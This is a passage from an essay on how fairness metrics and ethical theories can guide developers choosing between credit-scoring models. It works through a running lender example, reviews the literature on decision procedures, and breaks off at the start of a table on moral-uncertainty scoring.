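*Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures* (Sahlgren, 2023) applies North's account to machine learning. A fairness measure stands in for a principle, such as that a lender should treat men and women as equals. Sahlgren counts the measure as action-guiding if a developer can use it to work out how to comply with that principle in the situation at hand. The measure must meet five conditions and the developer two, shown here with examples of how a lender could fail them.

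| Condition | What it requires | A failure in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The measure tracks what makes a model unfair | A rule to equalize approval rates between "groups", with no account of which groups matter |
| Consistency | Identical models get identical verdicts | A committee rejects a model in May and accepts it in June, though nothing has changed |
| Determinacy | Each model is forbidden, permitted or required, and the verdicts rank the models | A rule to keep the approval gap "reasonable" |
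| Scope | The measure covers a well-defined and sufficiently broad class of cases | A mortgage rule at a lender that mostly issues credit cards |
| Coherence | The prescriptions fit the facts | A demand that a useful model equalize all three measures when the groups repay at different rates |
| Constituency | The developer knows that the principle applies to them | A developer who thinks fairness is the legal department's job |
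| Affordances | The developer has, or can get, the necessary beliefs, skills and resources | A rule about ethnic groups at a lender with no record of ethnicity |

Sahlgren thinks that most existing measures fail the explanation condition, because their formulas leave users to decide which groups to compare. This is less serious in lending, since anti-discrimination laws already list many of the groups. Missing data can be a harder problem. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, point out that the traditional way to prevent discrimination is to leave attributes such as gender out of the data, and that without them nobody can detect a disparity between groups.

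### Guidance toward an ideal

A criterion that demands the impossible can still be of some use. According to North, Rawls thought a theory of justice guides people by describing a just society for them to aim at, and by helping them identify the most urgent injustices, those furthest from that ideal. North calls this indirect guidance and finds it unsatisfactory, because citizens also want to know what to do now. For example, a voter in a referendum may have to choose between public funding of political parties and unlimited private donations. If a principle of justice requires that all citizens have a fair chance of political influence, and unlimited donations would prevent this, the principle directly rules out voting for them.

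The objection is weaker if one never expected a theory to answer such questions. In *Art of the Possible?*, Chahboun (2020) examines the charge that ideal theory, which works out what justice would require if everyone complied, is useless in the actual world. Chahboun concludes that ideal theory's usefulness depends partly on what one means by "action-guidance" and partly on what one expects political theory to do.

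The lender can treat equality on all three fairness measures as an ideal of this kind. Over the years, the ideal could give the lender a reason to investigate why group B repays less often, or to look for better information about applicants. It helps much less in choosing a model this year. If the lender adds up the three gaps, M3 comes closest to the ideal with a total of 40.1 points, just ahead of M2 with 40.3 and M4 with 40.6. If the lender compares only each model's largest gap, M2 comes closest at 15.5 points, and M3 is far behind at 30. Someone must decide how to measure distance from an ideal before using it to rank models, and the ideal does not settle that.

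### Two kinds of indeterminacy

Most of the lender's difficulty concerns determinacy. In Chahboun's terms, a criterion is empirically indeterminate if people who know all the relevant facts still can't use it to tell whether an option is acceptable. It is normatively indeterminate if it contains several requirements but does not specify which takes precedence.

The approval gap is empirically indeterminate on its own because it includes no threshold between acceptable and unacceptable gaps. The developer knows that M3's gap of 4.5 points is better than M2's gap of 15.5, but cannot tell from the measure whether M2 is good enough. Sahlgren argues that a measure needs such a threshold to guide action, and admits that setting one is a delicate moral exercise.

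The threshold need not be very exact, however. Suppose the lender always uses the most accurate model within its limit. Any limit from 4.5 points to just under 15.5 then selects M3, and any limit from 15.5 to just under 30.5 selects M2. Two directors who set the limit at 6 and 14 points would therefore choose the same model. The lender could also do without a threshold and make the gap as small as possible. That rule selects M4, no matter how much accuracy the lender has to give up.

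Normative indeterminacy arises once the lender cares about two measures. Suppose it limits both the approval gap and the gap in false positive rates to 10 points. Both limits are clear, but none of the five models meets both. M1 meets only the limit on false positives, M3 and M4 meet only the limit on approvals, and M2 and M5 meet neither. If approvals take precedence, the lender should choose M3, which is more accurate than M4 and has a smaller gap in false positive rates. If false positives take precedence, it should choose M1. If the lender raised both limits to 16 points, only M2 would meet both, but the lender would need a reason for the higher figure.

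Sahlgren proposes a second-order rule for resolving conflicts between objectives, such as always putting one objective first. Strict priority is easy to apply but hard to defend, because a lender that always put closing the approval gap first would accept thousands of extra mistakes to remove the last tenth of a point. An exchange rate between the two objectives would avoid this, though some philosophers doubt that all values can be measured on one scale.

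### An answer with reasons

Buijsman thinks a criterion should do two things. First, it should lead to a clear choice of fairness measure and trade-off, or to several options that are equally good in terms of fairness. Second, it should supply reasons that connect the choice to ideas about fairness and justice. He argues that without such reasons, a lender will find its trade-off hard to defend and society may not accept it. Drawing one of the four models from a hat would fail the second requirement because it gives the lender no reasons for the choice. A list of values supplies reasons but may fail the first, since the lender may still not know which model to use.

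A principle can be easy to use and still be wrong, as North observes. "Use the model that approves the most people" and "use the model that approves the fewest" are equally easy to follow, but the first selects M4 and the second selects M1. A principle with a respectable rationale can also be wrong. A lender that minimized the gap in average payoff for the sake of equality might, as in Wilms and Heitz's simulation, approve the people in one group who are least likely to succeed.

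It is less clear whether a criterion can be right but unusable. Smith quotes the philosopher James Hudson, who rejected one form of utilitarianism because nobody can be confident which act will have the best results in the very long run. Smith notes that moral rules against particular acts have a similar problem, since a juror may not know whether the defendant is guilty. In later work, Smith suggests that such theories need a ranked list of simpler guides, such as doing what is most likely to be right or what one's predecessor in office did. People should then use the highest-ranked guide they can apply. For example, a lender that could not predict how loans would affect its borrowers over a lifetime might instead compare the number of defaults it expects under each model.

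### One decision tree and several answers

The Fairness Compass, a decision tree by Ruf and Detyniecki of the insurer AXA, is the most explicit attempt to give developers usable instructions. It has nine kinds of question, and a user answers only those along one path. Buijsman fairly illustrates how it works with a well-meaning bank that reaches demographic parity by one path and predictive equality by another, but the tree branches at more points than his account suggests.

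The bank reaches demographic parity after only two answers, that it has a policy of boosting underprivileged groups and that it wants the same proportion of each group to get loans. Equal numbers would instead mean as many loans for group B's 2,000 applicants as for group A's 8,000. Ruf and Detyniecki add that such a policy puts accuracy second if the groups have different base rates. This amounts to a priority rule, which selects M4.

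A lender without such a policy must decide whether its fairness measure should reflect the groups' different repayment rates. The answer depends on what the lender thinks causes the difference. If it thinks its data describe the groups accurately, it will choose a measure that reflects the difference. If it attributes the difference to past discrimination and wants to correct for that, it can treat the groups as equal, which leads back to measures like demographic parity.

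If the lender says yes, it must then say whether it has a reliable record of the true outcomes. Buijsman's bank says it does. But a lender learns who defaults only among the people it has approved, so a cautious developer could reasonably answer no. In that case Ruf and Detyniecki advise against measures that depend on outcomes, which again leads the developer toward demographic parity. Two developers with the same values could therefore choose different measures because they disagree about whether the data are reliable.

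The developer who answers yes then chooses between precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, and recall, another name for the true positive rate. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest recall for loans, because a loan benefits the person who gets it. The final question is which type of error matters most. If the lender is most concerned about approving people who default, the criterion is predictive equality, on which M1 does best. If it is most concerned about refusing people who would repay, the criterion is equal opportunity, on which M4 has the smallest gap. The answer to this question alone can therefore change the lender's choice from a model at one end of the table to a model at the other.

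Even the choice of labels can change the result. If a credit modeller called default the positive outcome and gave the same answers as Buijsman, the tree would again lead to "predictive equality". But with the labels reversed, predictive equality means treating would-be repayers alike, which is what equal opportunity requires when repayment is the positive outcome, and M4 comes out best instead of M1. A careful user might notice the problem at the question about precision, where the advice depends on whether a positive prediction helps or harms the person.

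By Sahlgren's conditions, the tree does well at turning a set of answers into a fairness measure, but it usually doesn't determine which model to choose. Outside the policy path, it sets no limit on the disparity and no rate for trading accuracy for fairness. For low-risk uses, Ruf and Detyniecki would let developers relax the fairness objective by accepting a "manageable" degree of extra risk, but they do not say how much that is. The tree's most useful feature may be that its online version lets developers attach a reason to each answer. If one lender chose M1 and another chose M4, readers could tell from the recorded reasons whether the lenders disagreed about justice, about their data or only about labels.

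### What official frameworks leave open

Legislators and public agencies could spare developers some of these decisions by setting priorities themselves. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) argue that lawmakers and agencies have mostly avoided doing so. Their example is a court system that has to choose between three tools for predicting whether defendants would endanger the public if released before trial. Tool A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for black defendants and for men. Tool B makes errors evenly across race and gender but makes slightly more of them for everyone. Tool C is as accurate as A and as even-handed as B, but it uses more sensitive personal data. If the court gave privacy no weight, C would be the clear choice. If privacy counts, each tool is better than each of the others in some respect, so the court must rank accuracy, even-handedness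 and privacy or decide how much of one it would give up for another.

According to Bambauer and Zarsky, none of the official frameworks and blueprints for AI settles which the court should pick. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes obligations on privacy, bias, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility, but they find that it sets neither minimum levels nor relative priorities for them. In Sahlgren's terms, the Act would leave the lender with both kinds of indeterminacy.

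The American standards agency NIST was more open about the problem in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The agency accepts that "tradeoffs are usually involved" and that some characteristics "will be more or less important in any given situation". Bambauer and Zarsky quote this passage and regard the framework as the only prominent guidance to admit as much. The admission is useful, but a lender would still not know whether the approval gap matters more than accuracy in its own situation.

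Bambauer and Zarsky's most relevant example for a lender comes from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. The Blueprint illustrates discrimination with a lender whose system charged more to refinance the student loans of people who had attended a historically black university. The underlying study compared three invented applicants who were identical except that they had attended Howard University, New Mexico State University or New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky ask what exactly was wrong. Would the pricing still be discriminatory if Howard's graduates paid the same as those of a mostly white university with similar entry standards and career prospects? Does it matter whether black borrowers default less often than white borrowers on the same terms, or is the difference in offers enough? How much accuracy should a lender give up if the result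 is higher interest rates for everyone? They find no answers to these questions in the Blueprint.

Bambauer and Zarsky call this failure to set priorities abdication, and they think it leads to unpredictable criticism afterwards. If no one has settled in advance which form of fairness comes first, a critic can always find one that a model lacks. The lender could face criticism over M1 for its approval gap, or over M4 for approving so many people in group B who will default. They think politicians avoid choosing because sacrificing any value will anger someone, not out of bad faith.

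They propose that a model should count as "fair enough" if its developers made the trade-offs consciously and with care, unless a statute, regulation or court ruling settles how to resolve the conflict. Developers deserve criticism for a needless fault, meaning one that they knew of or could have discovered, and could have corrected without making the model much worse in other respects. The lender would deserve criticism for using M5, since M2 was available. Any of M1 to M4 could be fair enough.

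This is a sensible standard for deciding whom to blame, and it gives verdicts on what is permissible, but it is not a criterion for choosing among the four remaining models. It also depends heavily on what counts as "conscientious". Bambauer and Zarsky worry that companies could satisfy vague frameworks by ticking boxes and declaring almost anything fair. A company could satisfy Bambauer and Zarsky's own standard in much the same way, by writing a thoughtful memo about a decision it had already made.

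### How much to leave to judgement

Some of this vagueness may be justified, because the same framework has to serve lenders, hospitals and courts, and a limit that is right for loans could be disastrous for medical treatment. North notes that a narrowly drawn principle avoids indeterminacy only by covering very few cases. Some philosophers go further and doubt that any set of rules could capture what matters morally, a position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Reasoning* describes as prominent. If they are right, a developer cannot get from the lender's table to a decision by formula alone, and needs experience and good sense as well as principles.

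This is a good reply to anyone who wants a single number for all uses of AI, and to Buijsman if he expects a theory to leave developers nothing to decide. We don't usually call a law against careless driving useless just because it doesn't list every careless manoeuvre.

But people who exercise judgement still need to know what they are judging. Courts can apply a standard like careful driving partly because they have earlier cases to compare, while a developer choosing between M2 and M3 has very few. A more modest version of the complaint is therefore still justified, namely that guidance on fairness should identify which considerations count and provide some way to proceed when they conflict. That could be an order of priority, a limit for a particular use, or a named body that decides after hearing from the people affected.

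Without such a criterion, it is hard to tell a considered choice from a convenient one. By the earlier estimate, M1 earns the lender more than twice as much as M4. A director who preferred M1 for its higher earnings could say that the lender puts accuracy first, and a critic could not use a bare list of values to show that this was the wrong priority.

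## Why surveys of ethical theories give vague guidance

A developer who wants more than a list of values can turn to papers that review ethical theories. One of the most detailed, *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* by Lee, Floridi and Singh, draws on moral philosophy and welfare economics and proposes six steps for choosing a model. Buijsman objects that it gives very little guidance on the sixth step, the choice itself. The first five steps are more useful than this objection might suggest.

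### Six steps for a lender

The developer first defines ethical success by asking who gains from a more accurate model, whom each kind of error harms, and whether any basic rights are at stake. Lee, Floridi and Singh name three goals for credit. Accurate assessment protects lender and borrower from expensive defaults, wider access helps disadvantaged applicants, and limits on data collection protect privacy. They write that a successful model would achieve all three. But none of the lender's five models is best on both accuracy and access, so none meets this definition.

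The second step is to list the inequalities behind the difference in outcomes. Group B might repay less often because its members' parents had less money, because they have different skills or saving habits, or because employers discriminate against them. Developers can use a table in the paper to see which inequalities each of nine philosophical views accepts. Formal equality of opportunity allows any inequality as long as the opportunity was open to everyone, so it rules out only the discrimination. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity also rules out the effects of family wealth. Luck egalitarians, who think people should bear the results of their choices but not of their bad luck, accept differences due to saving habits but not those due to disability at birth. Strict egalitarians accept none of these inequalities.

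In steps three and four, the developer looks for faults in the lender's data and procedures, and then for remedies. The lender may have advertised too little in minority neighbourhoods, or its staff may have treated applicants unequally and so distorted the records. Many of the remedies are non-technical: the lender could advertise more widely, give staff fixed criteria for recommending one type of loan over another, or find a better measure of how stable people's incomes are. This advice is good and specific, and following it might lead to better models than the five in the table, but it does not help the developer choose among the models that remain.

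Step five introduces Key Ethics Indicators, which Lee, Floridi and Singh model on the performance indicators that companies use to track sales or costs. A Key Ethics Indicator is a measurable outcome that represents an ethical goal in a particular use. In hiring, for example, an employer might use staff turnover to measure job satisfaction and annual reviews to measure performance. The developer builds several models and measures each one on every indicator. In step six, the decision-maker chooses a model and records the decision.

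### The lending indicators

Lee and Floridi (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, had already worked out two such indicators for lending. They drew 50,000 approved and 50,000 refused applications from American mortgage records for 2011 and trained five common kinds of model to predict the lenders' decisions. They then imagined a lender with $1 billion that lends to the applicants most certain to repay until the money runs out. They measure financial inclusion by the expected value of these loans, which they calculate as the model's accuracy times the amount lent. They measure harm to minorities by the share of black applicants whom the lender refuses.

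A random forest was clearly better than naive Bayes, a simpler model that treats each feature as independent evidence. The forest's refusal rate for black applicants was 10.7 percentage points lower, and its loans had an expected value $55 million higher. The choice between a single decision tree and logistic regression was harder. The tree added $15.6 million in expected value, equivalent to 103 loans of median size, but its refusal rate for black applicants was 3.8 points higher. Lee and Floridi leave that choice to the lender's values and appetite for risk.

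The dollar figures make the stakes easier to grasp, but they add little to the usual measures. Because the amount lent is always $1 billion, $15.6 million of expected value equals 1.56 points of accuracy. If the lender in the running example had the same budget, M1 to M4 would have expected values of $846 million, $844 million, $838 million and $835 million, and would refuse 53%, 38%, 27% and 22.5% of group B, respectively. These figures again rule out only M5.

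The inclusion indicator has a more serious problem. The public records do not show who defaulted, so Lee and Floridi assume that everyone the lenders approved repaid and everyone they refused would have defaulted. "Accuracy" then means agreement with past lenders. Those lenders approved 52% of white applicants and 29% of black applicants in the sample, and Lee and Floridi review evidence of racial discrimination in mortgage lending. If some lenders rejected applicants who would have repaid because they were black, a model that repeated the mistake would score higher on financial inclusion. Lee and Floridi present the figures only as a demonstration, and a lender with its own repayment records could do better. Still, a developer can easily settle a contested question while defining an indicator at step five, before anyone reaches step six.

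Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, repeated the exercise on mortgage records from 2021. When the models had no information about race, the random forest again had the highest expected value, but this time it refused more black applicants than naive Bayes did, so the one clear verdict from the 2011 data no longer held. Samad and colleagues, most of whom work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, describe the method as a structured process for deliberation and say that the final choice depends heavily on the decision-maker's values. They suggest that a lender might prefer a moderate approach, which could mean a decision tree, a random forest or a nearest-neighbour model. Those are three of the five candidates, and it's odd to call the random forest moderate when it was at one end of the range in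 the models without information about race.

### Why the last step gets no weights

Lee, Floridi and Singh stop where they do because they regard fairness as inherently subjective, and so expect the decision-maker to supply the priorities. But many decision-makers turn to ethical theories because they do not know what their priorities should be.

The lists also give the wrong kind of information for this step. Most of the nine views in the table sort inequalities into acceptable and unacceptable, but to choose between M2 and M3, the lender needs to know whether narrowing the approval gap by 11 points is worth 60 more mistaken decisions. Even someone who had already settled on one of the nine views could not find the answer in the table.

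A second table in the paper links fairness measures to philosophies. It pairs maximum accuracy with the idea that people should get what they deserve, and demographic parity with strict equality of outcome. Lee, Floridi and Singh rightly warn that the matches are loose, so a developer cannot take the most direct approach of choosing a philosophy and looking up its measure. Equal opportunity, for instance, sounds like Rawls's principle, but a lender could satisfy the measure by equalizing true positive rates on data that already reflect discrimination. The lender could also satisfy it while financially harming people who were already badly off, which would be unjust under Rawls's theory.

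### What political philosophy offers a developer

Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, surveys philosophical work on discrimination and equality. Some of this work helps rule out bad arguments. A critic of M1 might object that it judges applicants by statistics about similar people instead of treating them as individuals. Binns reports the reply that all prediction generalises. An employer who gives applicants a productivity test instead of rejecting smokers still has to assume that people with the same score will work equally well. The objection therefore applies to all five of the lender's models and gives no reason to prefer one of them. Theories on which discrimination is wrong because it stems from contempt or hostility also provide no way to rank the models if the developer feels neither.

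Binns finds more help in debates about equality. One is about whether people should have equal welfare, resources, or capabilities (the ability and means to do certain things). Every loan approval may look like a benefit if resources should be equal, but a loan that ends in default may well be a harm if welfare should be. Another debate concerns Michael Walzer's idea that different principles of justice govern different spheres of life. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may suit economic matters such as job interviews and insurance, while equal outcomes may suit airport security, where checking one group more often could damage social solidarity even if base rates differ. Loans presumably belong with jobs and insurance, which would point the lender towards equal opportunity and so towards M4, the model with the smallest gap in true positive rates. The survey comes no closer than this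 to a recommendation for the lender, and it leaves open how much accuracy to give up.

The remaining questions are about responsibility and history. Luck egalitarians ask whether people chose the circumstances that lower their scores. Elizabeth Anderson objects that someone who gives up paid work to care for a relative has chosen a low income and still deserves support. A lender's records rarely show why an income is low, and Binns accepts that such information is usually missing. Binns quotes Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's remark that "Statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act". If group B defaults more often because lenders have charged its members more, lenders can hardly treat the difference in repayment as natural. But as Binns acknowledges, knowing the history may not settle which fairness measure applies. A lender might conclude that it owes group B something and still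 not know whether to provide it through M2, M3, M4 or lower interest rates.

### How adding theories removes verdicts

Suppose someone did the work that these surveys leave out and calculated what each theory implies for the lender. Let a repaid loan benefit the borrower by 1 and a default harm the borrower by 0.6, which is less than in the earlier calculation of average payoffs. The lender gains 0.2 from a repaid loan and loses 1 on a default. A utilitarian adds up the benefits to everyone. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off group counts only the benefits to group B. A strict egalitarian wants the smallest approval gap. Group A's results are the same under every model, so the calculation can leave them out.

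| Model | Total benefit from group B's loans | Group B's own benefit | Approval gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 736 | 716 | 30.5 |
| M2 | 648 | 760 | 15.5 |
| M3 | 520 | 756 | 4.5 |
| M4 | 460 | 750 | 0 |
| M5 | 536 | 696 | 15.5 |

Each repaid loan is worth 1.2 to the borrower and lender together, and each default is worth −1.6, so the total for M1 is 800 × 1.2 − 140 × 1.6 = 736.

Total benefit ranks the models M1, M2, M3, M4, and group B's own benefit ranks them M2, M3, M4, M1. The two rankings agree on three of the six pairs: M2 is better than both M3 and M4, and M3 is better than M4. They disagree on every pair that includes M1. A lender that relied only on the shared rankings could therefore rule out M3 and M4 and choose between M1 and M2. The approval gap ranks the models in the opposite order to total benefit, so if the lender adds it as a third criterion, the three criteria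 agree on no pair and the lender can no longer rule out any of the four models.

The same thing happens with any list of theories. If a verdict counts only when every theory supports it, the verdicts of a group of theories are the intersection of their separate sets of verdicts, and intersecting with one more set can never make the result larger. A new theory can remove a verdict but cannot add one. (Exact ties need a separate rule. M2 and M5 have the same approval gap, and M2 is better on the other two criteria, so the lender can reasonably treat the tie as no objection and still reject M5. Under that rule, a new theory could add a verdict, but only by breaking a tie that all the others had left.)

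Agreement can disappear quickly as a survey adds theories. If nine theories ranked models independently and at random, all nine would agree on which of two models is better in 1 of 256 cases on average. Real theories agree much more often, but surveys tend to include theories that differ.

This explains why a survey's guidance can become vaguer as the survey becomes more complete, even if it contains no mistakes. It also creates a difficulty for Buijsman, who works out what Rawls's theory implies and hopes that others will do the same for other philosophical perspectives. Even if each of those projects produced a clear answer, a developer who accepted only what the answers had in common might end up with none.

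The lender could go by a majority of the three criteria instead of requiring unanimity, and M2 would then beat each of the other models. But if the list also included the gap in true positive rates, M2 and M3 would tie, with two criteria favoring each, so the result depends on how many versions of each idea are on the list. Weighting the theories by one's confidence in them would also settle the choice, if someone could supply the weights.

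### Several values within one view

A survey of ethical theories presents rival accounts of what matters, many of which deny what the others affirm. Value pluralism is a single account, on which several basic values matter at once and do not reduce to one. The vague guidance that surveys give therefore does not show that any ethical view with many values must be vague, or that developers need a theory with only one.

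W. D. Ross gave the best-known version in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed duties such as keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, acting justly, helping others and not harming them. He thought each duty always counts for something and that the duty not to harm is usually stronger than the duty to help, but he gave no general ranking. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. Ross thought one should keep the promise, but that a much larger difference might justify breaking it. A survey that required unanimity could support neither conclusion if it included both utilitarianism and the view that promises are absolute, because utilitarians would break the promise in both cases and believers in absolute promises would keep it in both.

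A pluralist at the lender can likewise compare the sizes of gains and losses. Moving from M1 to M2 roughly halves the approval gap and benefits group B by 44, but lowers total benefit by 88, or about 6 for each point of the gap closed. Moving from M3 to M4 closes the last 4.5 points of the gap, but lowers total benefit by 60, or about 13 per point, and leaves group B slightly worse off. Even without exact weights, the pluralist can say that the case for moving to M2 is stronger, and that anyone who would move from M3 to M4 should normally be willing to move from M1 to M2. The exception is someone who thinks exact equality has special importance. Whether to move from M2 to M3 remains hard to decide.

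The objection to surveys does not refute pluralism, because guidance is vague when it doesn't explain how its considerations bear on one another, however many there are. Rawls's theory, which Buijsman chooses, also has more than one principle. It puts equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, then the benefit of the least advantaged, and this order is largely what makes the theory more definite than a list. If there are several basic values, a theory that recognises only one will give clear answers that are sometimes wrong.

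Pluralists still need to explain how developers should decide. Ross left the final judgement to one's perception of the particular case. If one director thought M2 was right and another M3, neither could use Ross's theory to show that the other was mistaken.

### An older dispute in medical ethics

Medical ethicists had much the same argument decades ago. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (first published in 1979) rests on four principles: respect for autonomy, not doing harm, doing good, and justice. Lee, Floridi and Singh use the same four and add a fifth, explicability, which requires that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it.

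In *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert argued that such principles do not guide action. They saw the principles as little more than names for things to think about, with no systematic relation to each other and no underlying theory to settle conflicts between them. For example, a doctor who learns that justice matters knows that it is important how hospitals distribute treatment, but not which distribution is just. Clouser and Gert recommended a unified theory instead, with specific moral rules and a procedure for deciding when someone may break one. Gert accepted that even this would leave some disagreements unresolved.

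Defenders of the principles replied that nobody should expect to apply them in their general form. In another 1990 paper, Henry Richardson described how people can make a norm more specific by adding who must do what, when, and by what means, until it fits the case at hand. Beauchamp and Childress adopted this idea in later editions. "Respect autonomy", for example, can become a rule that doctors should follow the written instructions patients gave while still competent. Other doctors can apply and criticise such a rule, unlike a judgement about a single patient. Richardson judges a more specific norm by whether it makes a person's norms as a whole more coherent.

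The lender could try this with two principles, that it should widen group B's access to credit and that it should not harm borrowers. It could make them specific by lowering group B's cut-off for as long as the additional borrowers benefit on average. If a repaid loan benefits a borrower by 1 and a default harms them by 0.6, more than 37.5% of the additional borrowers must repay. In the step from M1 to M2, 47% of them do, but in the step from M2 to M3 only 36% do, so the lender would choose M2. But the lender could instead decide to equalize approval rates as long as its loans do group B more good than harm overall. M4 easily meets that condition, with a net benefit of 750.

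Both rules are clear, and each is a reasonable reading of the same two principles. Clouser and Gert could fairly ask what makes one better than the other, and coherence alone may not settle that. But the disagreement is now much narrower. The directors have to decide whether benefits to some members of group B can make up for harm to others whom the lender approves only to close the gap. That is a better question to ask a board or a regulator than whether it believes in doing good or in justice.

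### What surveys do well

A good survey can reveal assumptions a developer did not know they were making. For example, Lee, Floridi and Singh connect a lender's policy of maximising accuracy alone with the idea that people should get the loans they deserve, though the lender may think the policy avoids ethics. They add that biased data would produce undeserved results even by that standard.

Surveys also include considerations that the standard measures leave out. One of Lee, Floridi and Singh's best examples is forgiveness. American credit reports drop many missed payments after seven years. This may make predictions less accurate, and it treats careful and careless borrowers alike, but people widely accept it because one bad decision should not shut someone out of credit for good. Developers can cite this precedent when they have to explain why a lender might give up some accuracy. Another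 example is privacy, since lenders can use browsing histories to assess people without credit records, but these applicants then have to give up more privacy than other customers do. Buijsman agrees that developers should consider such concerns.

Public agencies also have a political reason to consult more than one theory. They act for people with different moral views, and those who reject Rawls could reasonably ask why his theory should determine who gets a loan. Officials who have read a survey at least know what objections to expect. They may also find that no theory supports some of the options, such as M5.

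### Whether guidance changes what developers do

All of this assumes that developers who receive ethical guidance will use it. The best-known experiment on this tested a code of conduct, not a survey of theories. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, and asked them to choose between two actions in each or say they were unsure. A randomly selected 78 participants received the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The other 90 read only that their imaginary company had strong ethical standards.

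The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any scenario, among either students or professionals. One scenario asked whether to copy data to a personal hard drive to work at home. Of the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had received the code would have copied the data, compared with 6 of the 56 who had not received it.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics*, a review of AI guidelines, treats this experiment as evidence that the effectiveness of codes is "almost zero".

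That conclusion is stronger than a null result can support. With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, of roughly 27 percentage points on an evenly split scenario. The claim in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) also concerns behaviour, whereas the questionnaire measured what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect. Interview evidence is also mixed. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) cites 57 interviews on business ethics, from 2001, which suggested that fewer than half of codes influence behaviour.

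One incidental result may be more useful to people who write guidance. In a scenario about software that evades an official test, 19 students mentioned the similar Volkswagen emissions scandal. None of them would have written the software, while students who did not mention the scandal were more willing to (p = 0.013). The researchers did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a specific precedent guides people better than a general principle.

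*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the work of building models. About 400 engineers wrote programs to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. One group had representative training data, and the other three had data with realistic gaps. Of those three, one got only the data, one also got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting the data. Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing their variance rather than their bias. Engineers who understood the guide did reduce bias, but most did not follow it, and the resulting programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

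*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes a company experiment with a similar outcome. Lectures and a test of unconscious bias made employees more aware of bias and more motivated to correct it, but their decisions did not improve. According to the paper, this was because nobody had shown them how to adjust their answers. The parallel with the lender is loose, since the employees were making their own judgements rather than choosing between models.

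None of these experiments involved developers choosing from a set of undominated models. To test Buijsman's complaint directly, researchers could give the lender's table to several groups of developers, some with a survey of theories and others with a single theory or a specific rule. They could then compare how often the members of each group chose the same model and what reasons the members gave.

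## Scoring models across several ethical theories

The surveys leave developers to combine the implications of different theories. Loi and Christen (2021), in *Choosing how to discriminate*, propose two ways to take several conflicting moral principles into account and still reach a verdict. Their example is an insurer that can set premiums with a very accurate model or with a less accurate one that treats men and women more alike. They call their method "a modest proposal which sketches" how the principles could be combined, and accept that it would need empirical testing before use.

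### Moral reasons on both sides

A model may predict risk from people's incomes, cars or shopping. One sex or ethnic group may then pay more on average, even if the model has no record of sex or ethnicity. Loi and Christen call this indirect discrimination and give four principles that can count against it:

- The choice principle: nobody should be worse off because of something they did not choose, such as their sex.
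- The other people's choice principle: nobody should be worse off because of what others choose. For example, a man who just likes the look of football kit may pay more for life insurance because other buyers drink heavily and get hurt in riots.
- The worthy choice principle: people should not pay more because of choices that benefit society, such as living in a dangerous neighbourhood to help the community there.
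- The unjust statistical facts principle: people should not benefit from a statistical difference that they created by treating another group unjustly. If one ethnic group's discrimination at work shortens the lives of another group, its members cannot cite those shorter lives to justify their own lower premiums.

On the other hand, inaccurate predictions can cause harm. If premiums ignore risk, the safest customers may decide insurance is a bad deal and leave. The average claim then rises, the insurer raises its premiums, and more customers leave, until only the riskiest remain. Economists call this adverse selection. Accurate premiums can also encourage people to take fewer risks.

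Loi and Christen assess these effects using three theories: utilitarianism, egalitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Egalitarians do not always oppose unequal premiums. Suppose poor villagers in an earthquake zone pay more for home insurance than rich city dwellers, and equal premiums would drive the insurer out of business. An egalitarian could still prefer the unequal premiums, because an earthquake would leave uninsured villagers even further behind.

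### A weighted sum

Loi and Christen's first method comes from the philosophy of moral uncertainty, which studies what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is correct. A person's credence in a theory is their confidence, from 0 to 1, that it is correct. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing that option if the theory is correct. The option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its choiceworthiness under each theory, weighted by the person's credence in that theory.

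MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend choosing the option with the highest total. They describe a doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. Giving the woman the whole dose would produce 50 units of welfare, giving it all to the chimpanzee would produce 100, and splitting it would produce 49 for each. The doctor thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it does not count at all. The expected choiceworthiness is therefore 50 for giving either patient the whole dose and 73.5 for splitting it. Splitting the dose is slightly wrong whichever view is correct, but it avoids the risk of a serious wrong.

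They also argue, more generally, that moral and factual doubt should be treated alike. Someone who won't eat persons might be unsure whether chickens are persons, but unable to tell whether the doubt is about chickens' minds or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if the right decision about eating chicken depended on which it was.

In Loi and Christen's example, an insurer has three algorithms. A1 is the most accurate and discriminates most against one sex. A2 avoids indirect discrimination but is too inaccurate for any insurer to sustain in a free market, so choosing it amounts to having no such insurance. A3 is in between. The worthy choice principle does not apply, because people do not normally choose their sex.

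| Principle | Credence | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
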